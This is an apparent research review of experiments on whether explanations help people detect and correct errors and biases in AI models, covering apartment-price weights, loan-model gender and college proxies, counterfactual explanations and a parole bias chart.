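Many people who missed the colour bias reasoned that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. They were looking for a rule, but the bias was only a tendency. These participants also had an easier task than an auditor does, because the researchers had listed the attributes, so nobody had to think of colour unprompted.

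### Heatmaps against similar examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. They planted no bias, and the task is closer to the everyday use of a model's advice. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

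A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third, which made the classifier fail.

| Extra information | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
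| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The unrelated heatmap came from separate software that highlights the main object in any picture. It was about as useful as GradCAM, which suggests that people gained little from GradCAM's information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Among 11 machine learning experts, those shown similar images also did better than those shown GradCAM heatmaps (77% against 68%).

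On dog breeds, every group scored below about 67%, the score a person would have got by rejecting every label. Most people don't know enough about dogs to use the extra evidence, and on the altered dog pictures, any explanation tended to make them accept the wrong label.

Heatmaps did better on unaltered pictures of everyday things. The researchers estimated that, with pictures in their natural proportions, the classifier alone would be right about 81% of the time, people shown its label and confidence about 85%, and people shown heatmaps up to 89%. But this benefit concerns single predictions, and the evidence that best helps people check one answer may be of little use for finding a bias. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, training images did not help people distinguish the faulty model from the sound one.

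### Newer methods

No one seems to have repeated the comparison between warned and unwarned users with newer explanation methods. Instead, researchers have recently tried to remove the need to know the signal in advance.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have AI models caption them, and use a language model to list the recurring concepts. In their tests, this revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a way to find spurious concepts in image classifiers without labels for the bias. The method recovered the known cue in two standard test datasets, but in photographs of celebrities the concepts it found only partly matched gender, the labelled attribute. Suppressing the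 top-ranked concepts raised accuracy for the least accurately classified group by up to 17.9 percentage points in one dataset and 10.4 in another. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes hypotheses about a classifier's biases, tests them in experiments and revises them.

These methods can list suspect variables, but a person still has to decide which are illegitimate. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks participants to mark spurious concepts in two recent kinds of model that are designed to be readable. The researchers told participants that such models take shortcuts and gave wolves on snow as an example. For one of the models, they also added possible spurious concepts to the list. Success under these conditions would not show that unwarned users would object to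 spurious concepts.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, give a reason to expect that many users would not reject a faulty model. They simulated an AI that judged whether people on railway tracks were in danger, and explained each judgement with other images that the AI treated as similar. The features these images shared showed what the AI was using, such as a person's distance from the tracks or irrelevant background scenery. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it used relevant features such as distance. They generally did not mind when it also used the background, and sometimes they preferred it. They may have taken the closer match between the images as a sign of precision.

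Additional information can also make a bad model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 people judged a discriminatory model using explanations with different amounts of extra material, such as statistics on the model's accuracy. The researchers examined whether participants noticed discrimination by race or gender, and concluded that the extra material led to unjustified support for the model. Such statistics can be correct but irrelevant to whether the model treats people fairly.

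## Apartment prices: visible weights and an overlooked mistake

In the image experiments, the faulty model relied on something it should have ignored, such as a hospital tag. A model can also go wrong when all its variables are sensible, as the lender's score may for an applicant with an income of 300,000. The user then has to notice that the case is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people correct such errors better when they can see the model's weights, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In three of their four experiments, people who saw the weights corrected the error less, contrary to what the researchers expected.

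### One model, presented in four ways

The researchers recruited 3,800 online workers in the United States and registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They saw eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

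The researchers built two linear models. One used only bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight features but had the same weights for those two. Half the participants with a model saw its weights, and the other half saw only which features it used and its predicted price. Both models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

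The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The researchers put two unusual apartments at the end because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

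### A sensible rule and an odd apartment

The two-feature model calculated the price in dollars as

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

Here is the calculation for three one-bedroom apartments from the experiments:

| | One bathroom, 750 sq ft | Two bathrooms, 750 sq ft | Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $350,000 | $700,000 | $1,050,000 |
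| Floor area | $750,000 | $750,000 | $726,000 |
| Adjustment | −$260,000 | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| Model's price | $840,000 | $1,190,000 | $1,516,000 |
| Actual price | $849,000 | $649,000 | None |

The model was only $9,000 off for the apartment with one bathroom, but $541,000 too high for the one with two. The researchers invented the apartment with three bathrooms, so it had no actual price, but they were confident that $1.5 million was too much for a one-bedroom apartment of that size. Prices in their materials support this, since three real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 788 square feet sold for between $649,000 and $1.17 million.

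Adding $350,000 per bathroom is reasonable for ordinary apartments. Every ordinary apartment in the experiment with two bathrooms also had at least two bedrooms, so an extra bathroom usually meant a larger home. In the invented apartment, the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the price without adding a bedroom.

In an earlier draft of the paper, the researchers explain that neither model used the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The eight-feature model included the number of bedrooms but had no term for an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. An attribution chart for the invented apartment would show a large contribution from bathrooms, which most people would expect in an expensive home.

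### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. This did not make their own estimates noticeably better. The average distances in the first experiment were:

| What participants saw | From their guess to the model's price | From their estimate to the model's price | From their estimate to the actual price |
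|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

The model was off by less than $180,000 on average, so people would have been more accurate if they had copied it. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They found no significant difference (p = 0.5, so a gap this large would often arise by chance).

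The model priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million, well above a good estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to that price than people who did not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The effect was small. Whether people saw the weights explained about 1% of the variation in how far their estimates were from the model's price.

For the apartment with two bathrooms, the distance between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ significantly among the four groups (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379). But this apartment also had an actual price, and the estimates of people who saw the weights were further from it (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001).

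These two results are compatible because the distance from the model's price ignores direction. An estimate $100,000 above that price counts the same as one $100,000 below it, although only the lower one corrects the model's error. The model also contributed to people's errors on the apartment with two bathrooms, since people without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. On ordinary apartments, having a model helped.

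The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case unfamiliarity with New York prices had affected the result. This time the researchers predicted that visible weights would reduce corrections. For the apartment with three bathrooms, visible weights did reduce corrections (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001), and visibility accounted for about 3% of the variation. For the apartment with two bathrooms, the difference in distance from the model's price was again not significant (p = 0.069), but people who saw the weights were again less accurate.

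The distance between a person's estimate and the model's price is an indirect measure of whether they noticed the error. Someone might lower an estimate because of the bathrooms or because of a vague feeling that the apartment was too expensive. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a correction does not prove the person understood why the model was wrong. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment on bike demand that measures error detection more directly. Participants are scored on their predictions and on whether they can identify where a model performs poorly. The correct answers are the regions where a model trained on undersampled data diverges most from one trained on all the data.

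### Estimating before seeing the model

The third experiment had 1,000 new participants, and the researchers excluded one who had technical difficulties. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned anything about the model. They then saw each apartment again, along with their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate.

In this experiment, people who saw the weights corrected the model's price about as well as people who did not. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the difference was negligible (p = 0.847). The researchers suggest that making an estimate first led people to look carefully at each apartment.

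The experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Participants didn't guess the model's predictions, and they practised on three apartments without the model instead of ten with it. Any of these changes might have reduced the harm. To isolate the effect of estimating first, researchers would have to assign people at random to estimate before or after seeing the model and keep everything else the same.

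A small preliminary experiment suggests that the benefit may also wear off with use. Participants estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. People who saw the two-feature model's weights began to give first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned to add $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before showing anyone the model. An estate agent who used such a model every day would already know it when making a first estimate, so that estimate might contain the model's error.

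### A warning about the odd apartment

In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, because they suspected it had contributed to the harm. People who knew the weights could calculate a price of about $1.5 million, and seeing this figure might then have raised their own final estimate, an effect called anchoring. People who did not know the weights tended to guess a lower price, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the unusual layout.

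The researchers showed 800 new participants the two-feature model, with or without its weights. Half also saw a message on the unusual apartments that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The unusual apartments were the one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet and another with three bathrooms in just 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

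| Apartment | Model's price | Visible weights | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft, no warning | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 sq ft, warning | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 sq ft, no warning | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 sq ft, warning | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights took about $70,000 off the model's price for the larger apartment, while people who did not see them took off about $180,000. The difference was significant for both apartments (p < 0.001). Nobody was guessing the model's prediction, so anchoring on such a guess can't explain the difference.

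With the warning, both groups made larger corrections, and the difference between them disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996). For the smaller apartment, a gap of about $50,000 remained but was not significant (p = 0.101). Even with the warning, people valued the larger apartment at $1.27 million on average, more than the sale price of any of the three real one-bedroom apartments of similar size. The model's price, which they had seen before giving their own, probably still influenced them.

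The message named the two features whose combination was unusual and told people to consider them, so it came close to saying that the model was wrong. For practical use, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. This detector might give false alarms or miss some cases, and a less specific warning might help people less.

### Too much information, or the wrong kind of comfort?

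The researchers attribute the harm to visual information overload, in which a crowded display draws attention away from some of its items, rather than to calculations too difficult to hold in memory. On this account, people who looked at weights and sums were less likely to notice that the apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

Some later analyses of the first two experiments fit this explanation. People who saw all eight weights had the most to read, and on ordinary apartments they were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed its advice the least and made the largest errors in their own estimates. But their errors were only slightly larger. In the first experiment, the biggest difference in error between groups with a model was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

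Another explanation is that the weights reassured people. Suppose someone wonders why a one-bedroom apartment should cost $1.5 million. If the weights are visible, they can see that the apartment has three bathrooms, that each adds $350,000, and that the total is correct. Knowing where the price came from, they may not ask whether it makes sense. If the weights are hidden, the high price remains unexplained, and they may look at the apartment again.

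Both explanations fit the main results. A warning would help people who overlooked the layout because the display was crowded, as well as people who noticed the bathrooms but accepted them as a reason for the price. Making an estimate first could also help in either case, because people form an opinion of the apartment before they see the weights or the model's calculation.

Comparing two weights with eight does not settle whether overload caused the harm. If overload were the cause, showing eight weights should have done more damage than showing two. But for the apartment with three bathrooms, the effect of visible weights did not depend significantly on the number of features in either of the first two experiments (p = 0.069 and p = 0.129). In the fourth experiment, two weights and an adjustment were enough to cause the harm. That is little information, although participants also had eight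 facts about the apartment to read.

However, the eight-feature model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which compensated for that number's correlation with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may have taken this weight for a mistake. If overload from the extra information increased the harm and doubt about the model reduced it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

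The results for ordinary apartments are mixed on whether seeing the weights reassured people. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights followed the model's advice on these apartments slightly less closely than people who didn't (p = 0.016), the opposite of what we would expect if the weights made them trust the model in general. People who saw the two-feature model's weights said they were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the second experiment found no significant difference.

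The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the final one, and $m$ is the model's prediction. If someone first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and changes the estimate to $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5.

The researchers had planned to compare the two-feature model with visible weights to the eight-feature model with hidden weights. The averages were 0.64 and 0.60, which were not significantly different. The paper's appendix also compares everyone who saw weights with everyone who did not. People who saw weights moved further towards the model (p = 0.001). They averaged 0.64 for both models, while people who did not see weights averaged 0.55 for the two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature model. This fits the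 idea that visible weights make advice more convincing. But in the same experiment, visible weights did not reduce corrections for the unusual apartments, so any reassurance they gave did not lead to the error under study.

The experiments therefore can't separate overload from reassurance, and both may have contributed. The researchers didn't record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. A better test would vary the amount of information and its plausibility separately. One group could see two sensible weights, another could see two strange ones, and a third could see irrelevant numbers that take up as much space. Overload would be the better explanation if the irrelevant numbers made people miss the mistake as often as the sensible weights did, and reassurance would be if only the sensible weights had that effect.

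Other studies provide some support for each explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites a 100-person study by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations worsened response times and satisfaction, though neither measures how well people notice errors. The review also cites a 60-person study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to perceive how well a system performed, so an explanation's content seems to matter as well as its length.

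Participants described both problems in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns questions into database queries. Those who received the most detailed explanations found them long and complicated. One participant who received less detail wrote that the AI was "often wrong but still convincing." These comments don't show which problem caused people's mistakes.

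Reassurance would be especially worrying if a developer could choose which variables to show. Lakkaraju and Bastani found in 2020 that explanations listing only acceptable variables can raise people's trust in models that use forbidden ones. The bathroom weight, by contrast, accurately described the model, and it may have made people less careful without anyone intending it.

### How far the result applies

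Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the apartment experiments. The team found the effect in three samples, which makes a fluke unlikely. But the participants were all lay people who used linear models to estimate apartment prices in short online sessions. An experienced estate agent might notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms no matter how many weights were on the screen.

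*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a related experiment with 280 people, also compared showing a model's internals with hiding them. Showing the internals did not by itself significantly change people's average error (p = 0.09), and the estimated effect was small. This agrees with the results for ordinary apartments, but an average over many predictions can hide a harmful effect on a few unusual cases.

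Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, warning about unusual cases and asking people for their own estimates first. They don't argue against making models readable. They used the visible weights to design the unusual apartments, having seen that the models would overvalue extra bathrooms. But they were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, while the participants were valuing one apartment after another. The pneumonia team was also checking a model rather than using it to treat patients.

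Warnings about unusual cases would also do little against many kinds of bias. The lender's postcode penalty applies to a fifth of all applicants, and a detector would not flag most of them as unusual. Asking loan officers to make their own decisions first might help, but only if they do not already share the model's bias.

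## Loan decisions in which gender is visible or hidden behind a college

A loan model can be biased against every woman who applies, whereas the apartment model went wrong on a few odd homes. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who work with a biased loan model notice the bias and whether they correct it. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's college, which reveals gender if it is a women's college.

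### Two versions of the same bias

The researchers took about 14,000 loans from Prosper, an American micro-lending website. Borrowers had repaid some of the loans and fallen behind on the rest. The records did not include gender, because US law forbids lenders to consider it, so the researchers assigned each borrower an invented one. They deliberately introduced a bias by assigning genders so that 40% of women's loans had been repaid, compared with 60% of men's.

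They then invented a college for each applicant, based on gender. Most of the co-educational colleges had similar numbers of men and women, and the women's colleges had realistic proportions. All were liberal arts colleges of similar rank, so that prestige would not affect the results. Each women's college had a correlation with gender of at least 0.27, while no other numerical feature had one above 0.014. Real loan data may contain many weaker proxies, and a model can spread the effect across them, so this proxy should have been easier to find than most.

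Both models were logistic regressions. Participants saw each applicant's loan amount, loan purpose, occupation, employment status and state, along with either their gender or their college. They also saw the model's prediction of whether the applicant would complete the loan or pay late. Some participants were also given an explanation in the form of a bar chart based on the model's weights, with blue bars for features that counted towards a prediction of repayment and red bars for those that counted towards one of lateness.

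Each participant judged ten loan applications, five from men and five from women. The model accepted three of the men (60%) and two of the women (40%), so its demographic parity ratio was 0.67. American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A participant who accepted one of the women the model rejected, and otherwise followed the model, would have accepted men and women at the same rate.

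Participants finished these ten applications before fairness was mentioned. They then rated how fair the model was across genders and gave their reasons for disagreeing with it. Next, all participants learned the model's acceptance rates for men and women and that it failed the 80% rule. In the college version, about half also saw which colleges were associated with women, while the rest read only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race. Everyone then judged ten more applications and answered the same questions.

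The researchers recruited 369 people online and kept 350 after attention checks. Of these, 206 saw explanations and 144 did not.

### Gender noticed, college missed

Before the disclosure, the explanations had these effects:

| Measure | Gender model | College model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Participants who disagreed with the model because it was unfair | +33 points* | −3 points |
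| Women accepted | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men accepted | −4 points | 0 points |
| Parity ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Estimated accuracy | +4 points* | +2 points* |
| Good borrowers rejected | +7 points* | +3 points |
| Late payers accepted | −10 points* | −4 points |

Asterisks mark effects that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

People who saw a bar for gender were much more likely to call the model unfair, but people who saw a bar for the college were not. In both cases, those with explanations accepted fewer women. Each participant judged five women, so the 13-point drop for the gender model is equivalent to two in three participants each rejecting one more woman. The drop for the college model is equivalent to about one in three doing so.

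Participants' decisions were still more equal than the model's in every condition. They corrected part of the model's bias without the charts, perhaps unaware that it existed, and corrected less of it with the charts.

Their written comments suggest how this happened in the college version. Without a chart, people relied on their own opinions of a college, and one had never heard of Kenyon. When they had a chart, they tended to judge a college by the weight the model gave it. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", while others praised co-educational colleges of similar rank. A red bar next to a college can be innocently explained as a sign that the college is low quality, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for a red bar next to "female".

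### Why accuracy rose

The gain in accuracy looks like a point in the charts' favour, but it depends on how the researchers defined a correct decision. They knew whether each real borrower had repaid. They had then added a gender or college that the real borrower did not have, so they estimated how likely the altered applicant was to repay:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x, x^*) \propto \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x^*)\,P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=1)}$$

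Here $Y=1$ means the applicant repays on time, $x$ stands for the real facts, and $x^*$ is the invented gender or college. The same expression gives the probability of late payment, and the two probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a man and a woman apply for loans with identical details apart from gender, and those details give each a 50% chance of repaying. Adding gender changes the chances to 60% for the man and 40% for the woman. Someone who accepts the man and rejects the woman has an expected accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for someone who accepts both or rejects both. People therefore score higher on accuracy when they follow the bias that the researchers planted.

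The participants predicted repayment better if women in this imaginary market really repay less often. But the researchers meant the invented gap to simulate past discrimination, and if the records reflect that, the participants only became better at reproducing it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the altered applicants have no true outcome.

### What the disclosure changed

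The next table compares each group's answers before and after the disclosure:

| Version and disclosure | Fairness rating | Women accepted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no chart, told of bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender, chart, told of bias | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| College, no chart, told of bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| College, no chart, told of bias and colleges | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
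| College, chart, told of bias | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| College, chart, told of bias and colleges | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

Results improved most clearly in the college version, among people who saw the chart and learned which colleges were associated with women. They rated the model as less fair and accepted more women, and their parity ratio rose by 0.16. People who received the same information without a chart also came to see the model as unfair, but their parity ratio did not rise significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these people knew about the bias but could not tell how it had affected a particular applicant.

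Much of the improvement only made up for the harm the chart had done earlier. In the gender version, the parity ratio was 0.01 higher among people who had both the chart and the disclosure than among people who had neither. In the college version, it was 0.03 lower without the list of colleges and 0.03 higher with it. None of these differences was significant, although people with both were much more likely to call the model unfair. Based on these results, a lender aiming for equal treatment has little reason to introduce the chart and the disclosure together.

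It is also unclear whether the disclosure works better with a chart than without one. In the college version with full disclosure, the gains were 0.16 with a chart and 0.06 without one. The paper's standard errors imply that this difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it could be due to chance. In the gender version, the two gains were identical. No group judged the second ten applications without disclosure, so practice may account for some of the gains.

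### Why people who noticed did not correct

Participants learned from the disclosure about a difference between groups, but they judged one applicant at a time. Goyal and colleagues point out that without seeing the whole pool, participants had difficulty knowing which of the rejected women most deserved a loan. Some participants in the college version also had trouble remembering which colleges were which.

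The charts also showed reasons other than gender for rejecting a woman. One participant wrote, "The large amount of negatives aside from gender still point towards being late." That may have been true of that applicant, but it is easy to misjudge by counting the negative bars instead of adding up all the values. Suppose the bars are +0.4 for employment, −0.2 for the loan amount, −0.1 for the state and −0.3 for gender. They add up to −0.2, which points towards lateness. Without gender they add up to +0.1, which points towards repayment, even though two of the three remaining bars are negative.

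Some participants made this kind of mistake. Even after the disclosure, they agreed that an applicant would be late because she had more negatives than positives, although leaving out the biased feature would have reversed the balance. Participants could not have redone the model's calculation exactly, because it used 14 features from the loan data and they saw only five.

Participants could also answer "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. A neutral answer about a woman whom the model had rejected thus counted as another rejection, whatever doubts the participant had. After the full disclosure, many people in the college version mentioned the bias and then chose "neutral" or agreed that the woman would be late. A real lender would have to say yes or no, and it is unclear which these people would have chosen.

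Other participants knew about the bias but still trusted the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Before the disclosure, people who trusted AI more in general made less equal decisions, and in the college version they were also more likely to consider the model fair. Participants' gender was not significantly related to their ratings or decisions.

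Participants who corrected the bias did so almost entirely by accepting more women. Acceptance of men hardly changed, although the gender model also gave men an advantage, which someone using the charts consistently would have discounted. Everyone assigned a chart had it on the screen, whereas a loan officer may choose not to look at one.

### What would have changed the prediction

A model's weights are the same for everyone, so they do not show whose prediction depended on a feature. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared a list of weights with explanations of individual cases. The model in the study used race, age, the seriousness of the charge and earlier convictions to predict whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Race had a small weight, so it decided the outcome only for people near the boundary between being predicted to reoffend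 and not to reoffend. The researchers found 23 people whose prediction would change if their recorded race were different.

They recruited 160 online workers, each of whom rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- the model's weights, drawn as rows of plus and minus signs;
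- for each characteristic, the share of people in the training data with the predicted outcome;
- the changes that would reverse this defendant's prediction;
- the outcomes of identical or similar people in the training data.

Half the participants judged a model trained on the original data, and the other half judged one trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration changed the model's weight for African-American defendants from 0.177 to −0.036.

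Participants rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. They distinguished race-dependent predictions from the others better when the explanation stated what change would reverse the prediction than when it listed feature weights (p = 0.02). This makes sense, because participants could read that a particular defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white. Participants who saw the weights had to work out that the defendant's other features nearly cancelled out.

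A third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and even the explicit statement did not lead them to rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. The researchers had to account for these views before they found statistical evidence that statements about reversal were the best at exposing bias in the original model.

Dodge and colleagues measured participants' ratings, not their decisions, and the participants were not judges. Telling readers what would have reversed the model's decision would also not have solved the college problem by itself. They might learn that the model would have accepted the applicant if she had attended a different college, but they would still need to know that hers was a women's college.

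### Overrides that follow the highlighted words

Visible gender did change people's decisions in an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI model. The model's errors followed gender stereotypes, so it tended to mistake female professors for teachers and male teachers for professors.

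The researchers trained two models that made the same recommendations, one relying on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job. Participants saw either one model's most predictive words, highlighted with LIME, or no explanation. Because the recommendations were identical, any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the highlighting.

People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model as less fair and overrode it more often against the stereotype, for example by identifying more women as professors. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study, reports an increase in overrides of 4.5 percentage points compared with people who saw job-related words. But people changed correct recommendations as readily as wrong ones, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

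The errors did become more evenly distributed between men and women, but this can happen without better judgement. Suppose the model labels ten women as teachers, and five of them are professors. Someone who suspects bias and changes four of the ten labels at random will, on average, correct two and make two wrong. The number of correct labels stays at five, but the number of women professors labelled as teachers falls from five to three, and two women who are teachers are now labelled as professors.

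When the highlighted words were relevant to the job, people's decisions reinforced the stereotypes and the disparity in errors grew. This model made the same biased errors as the other one, but its explanation looked reasonable. The college chart in Goyal and colleagues' study had a similar effect.

It is less clear why visible gender made errors more equal in the biographies but acceptance less equal in the loans. One possible reason is that gendered words gave people no reason to think someone was a teacher, so once they discounted those words, nothing in the explanation supported the recommendation. The loan chart also showed employment and loan size, which could justify a rejection even to someone who ignored gender. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying only the number of legitimate reasons shown beside a protected variable. The studies also measured different outcomes,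 errors in one and acceptance rates in the other.

A study of bids in rental housing markets agrees more closely with the loan results. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin varied how racially biased an AI aid was and whether it gave explanations. Making the aid more biased and adding explanations each made people's decisions more unequal across racial groups. They attribute part of this to people responding to the AI differently depending on the racial group.

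The effect did not seem to last. Wang, Liang and Yin report that once people went back to deciding alone, their decisions no longer showed significant unfairness between racial groups, regardless of how biased the aid had been or whether it had included explanations. Goyal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the unfairness continued after people lost access to the AI, but this contradicts the study's own summary.

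### A chart of the bias itself

If people can't work out group bias from weights, a tool could display the bias directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, designed such a chart for decisions about parole. It reports how differently the AI performs for two ethnic groups, using the share of people refused parole who did go on to reoffend:

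$$S = \left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\right)_{\text{majority}} - \left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\right)_{\text{minority}}$$

Of the people the AI would refuse, $TP$ is the number who later reoffended and $FP$ is the number who did not. If 70% of refusals in the majority group and 50% in the minority group were justified, the bias is 20 percentage points. A red line on the chart marks the bias, and bars show how much each feature contributes to it.

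To calculate a bar, the researchers propose a form of permutation importance that measures the change in bias, instead of accuracy, after shuffling a feature:

$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

Here $S_{kj}$ is the bias after the $k$-th shuffle of feature $j$, and $K$ is the number of shuffles. If the bias is 20 points and averages 5 points when the number of earlier crimes is shuffled, that feature contributes 15 points. For the loan model, a chart like this could have a long bar for the college, so readers could see that it contributes to the bias without knowing anything about colleges.

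However, the researchers filled the experiment's charts with random numbers instead of results from the method, half of them representing high bias and half low bias. They also chose the AI's recommendations so that, for every combination of sex, ethnicity and later reoffending, the AI advised granting parole as often as refusing it. The recommendations therefore treated the groups equally and were right half the time. Charts that showed strong bias did not describe the advice next to them, so the study tests how people react to a warning about bias, not whether they can detect or correct real bias.

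The participants were 48 Americans, with equal numbers of African-American and white men and women. They made parole decisions about profiles based on real criminal records, under three conditions presented in varying order. The researchers had copied each criminal history across both sexes and both ethnic groups, so neither sex nor ethnicity was related to reoffending.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With AI advice and bias chart |
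|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between ethnic groups | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, because the gap shrank and most of their other measures gave similar results. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, gives a reason to doubt this. They calculated the gap for each participant and ignored its direction. A participant deciding alone judges only four applicants from each group, so one extra mistake produces a gap of 25 points. A participant who is right 60% of the time for both groups would still have an average gap of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32.

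The reported gaps follow this pattern closely, so the larger number of decisions may account for much of the improvement. The researchers report that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the differing numbers of decisions. But the observed gaps are so close to those expected by chance that the experiment can't show how much the chart contributed.

The same problem may affect another result. The average share of a person's refusals that were justified was 45% for people deciding alone and 63% for people with the chart. Half the candidates had reoffended, so an accuracy of 60% means that more than half of all refusals, pooled across people, were justified. Low scores among people who refused few candidates must therefore have pulled the average down to 45%, and such scores are more common when each person makes only eight decisions.

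People agreed with the AI 56.6% of the time with the chart and 58.9% without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.305). When asked about the chart, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. They also found the tool harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 73 without it.

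A stronger test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition and calculate the chart from a model that was actually biased. Distrusting a high reading could then improve people's decisions, and the researchers could check whether people overrode the model more often when its bias had caused a mistake.

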